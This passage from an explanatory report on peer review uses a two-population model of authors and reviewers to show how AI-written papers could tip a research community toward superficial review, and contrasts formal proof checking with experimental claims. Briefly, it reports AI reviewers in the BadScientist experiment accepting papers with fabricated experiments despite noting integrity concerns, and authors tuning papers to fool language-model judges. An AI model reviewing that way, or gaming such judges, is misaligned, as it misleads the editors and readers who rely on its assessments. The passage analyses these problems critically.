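All the estimates above assume that authors write the same papers whether or not a checker reads them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* drops this assumption. Liu and colleagues model a community in which authors either do exploratory research or aim mainly for acceptance, and reviewers either assess papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Both groups gradually shift towards whichever approach benefits them more.

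Let x be the share of authors who aim mainly at acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. In the model,

authors' gain from aiming at acceptance = α + βy

reviewers' gain from superficial review = γ + κx

In the case that most concerns Liu and colleagues, α and γ are negative, so exploratory research and careful review are worthwhile when everyone else practises them. The other two numbers are positive, so superficial reviews make it more rewarding to aim for acceptance, and many papers written for acceptance make careful review more burdensome.

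For example, if α = −2 and β = 5, authors gain from aiming at acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. If γ = −3 and κ = 5, reviewers gain from superficial review once more than 60% of authors aim at acceptance. A community below both thresholds moves towards exploratory research and careful review, while one above both moves towards superficial review and papers written for acceptance. If a community is above only one threshold, the outcome depends on its starting point and on which group adapts faster. If AI makes papers written for acceptance easier to produce and α rises to −1, the threshold for authors falls from 40% to 20%.

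Both outcomes are stable, so a small reform may fail once the bad one is established. Authors who change their behavior alone still face superficial reviewers, while reviewers who do so still have too many papers to review. But temporary support for careful review can have a lasting effect if it moves the community far enough to settle into the good outcome.

The model describes a mechanism and does not forecast what any conference will do. Liu and colleagues chose its inputs for illustration, and real authors and reviewers have more than two options. Liu and colleagues also point out that κ need not be positive. If a venue has more reviewers, or if claims become easier to verify, extra papers need not push reviewers towards superficial review. Making claims easier to verify is therefore a reason to use the evidence records described earlier.

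Some adaptation is welcome, because an author who knows that a program will trace every number has a reason to save the results and report them correctly. When a language model judges the text instead, an author can more easily get a better judgment without improving the research. Liu and colleagues cite the BadScientist experiment, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that reported experiments nobody had run. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

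*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, which draws on 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that tests on a fixed set of papers can overrate an AI reviewer once authors can query it and adapt their papers. A planted-error test uses a fixed set of papers that nobody has rewritten to get past the reviewer.

### Why experiments have no proof checker

In mathematics, a proof can be written as code that a computer checks, which avoids most of these problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by one of its models and withdrawn three of them a day later over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with such code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

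Such code writes out a proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. If a sign error breaks the argument, the check fails. The checker raises no false alarms about complete formal proofs, whether 5% or 30% of the papers are flawed. The author also has to repair a failed proof before anyone else spends time on it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. Human readers still have to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without such code.

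An experimental conclusion can't be checked the way a formal proof can, because the paper doesn't contain all of its support. A formal proof contains every step from the axioms to the theorem, and later discoveries can't overturn a valid one. The claim that component X raises accuracy depends partly on whether the runs took place as recorded, whether the training and test data were separate, which other runs the agent left out, and whether something else could explain the gain. No one can list every possible explanation in advance, and a new one can overturn the conclusion even when the numbers are correct, as happened with the shuffled data in Fujimura's run 018.

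Parts of an experimental paper allow a similarly strict check. A program can recompute a table from the saved results, and a formal proof can establish that a piece of code calculates a particular formula. If the record of the run is genuine, these checks could let a reader trust that a program classified 415 of 500 test items correctly. Whether the reader could also conclude that component X caused the improvement would still depend on which comparisons the experiment included.
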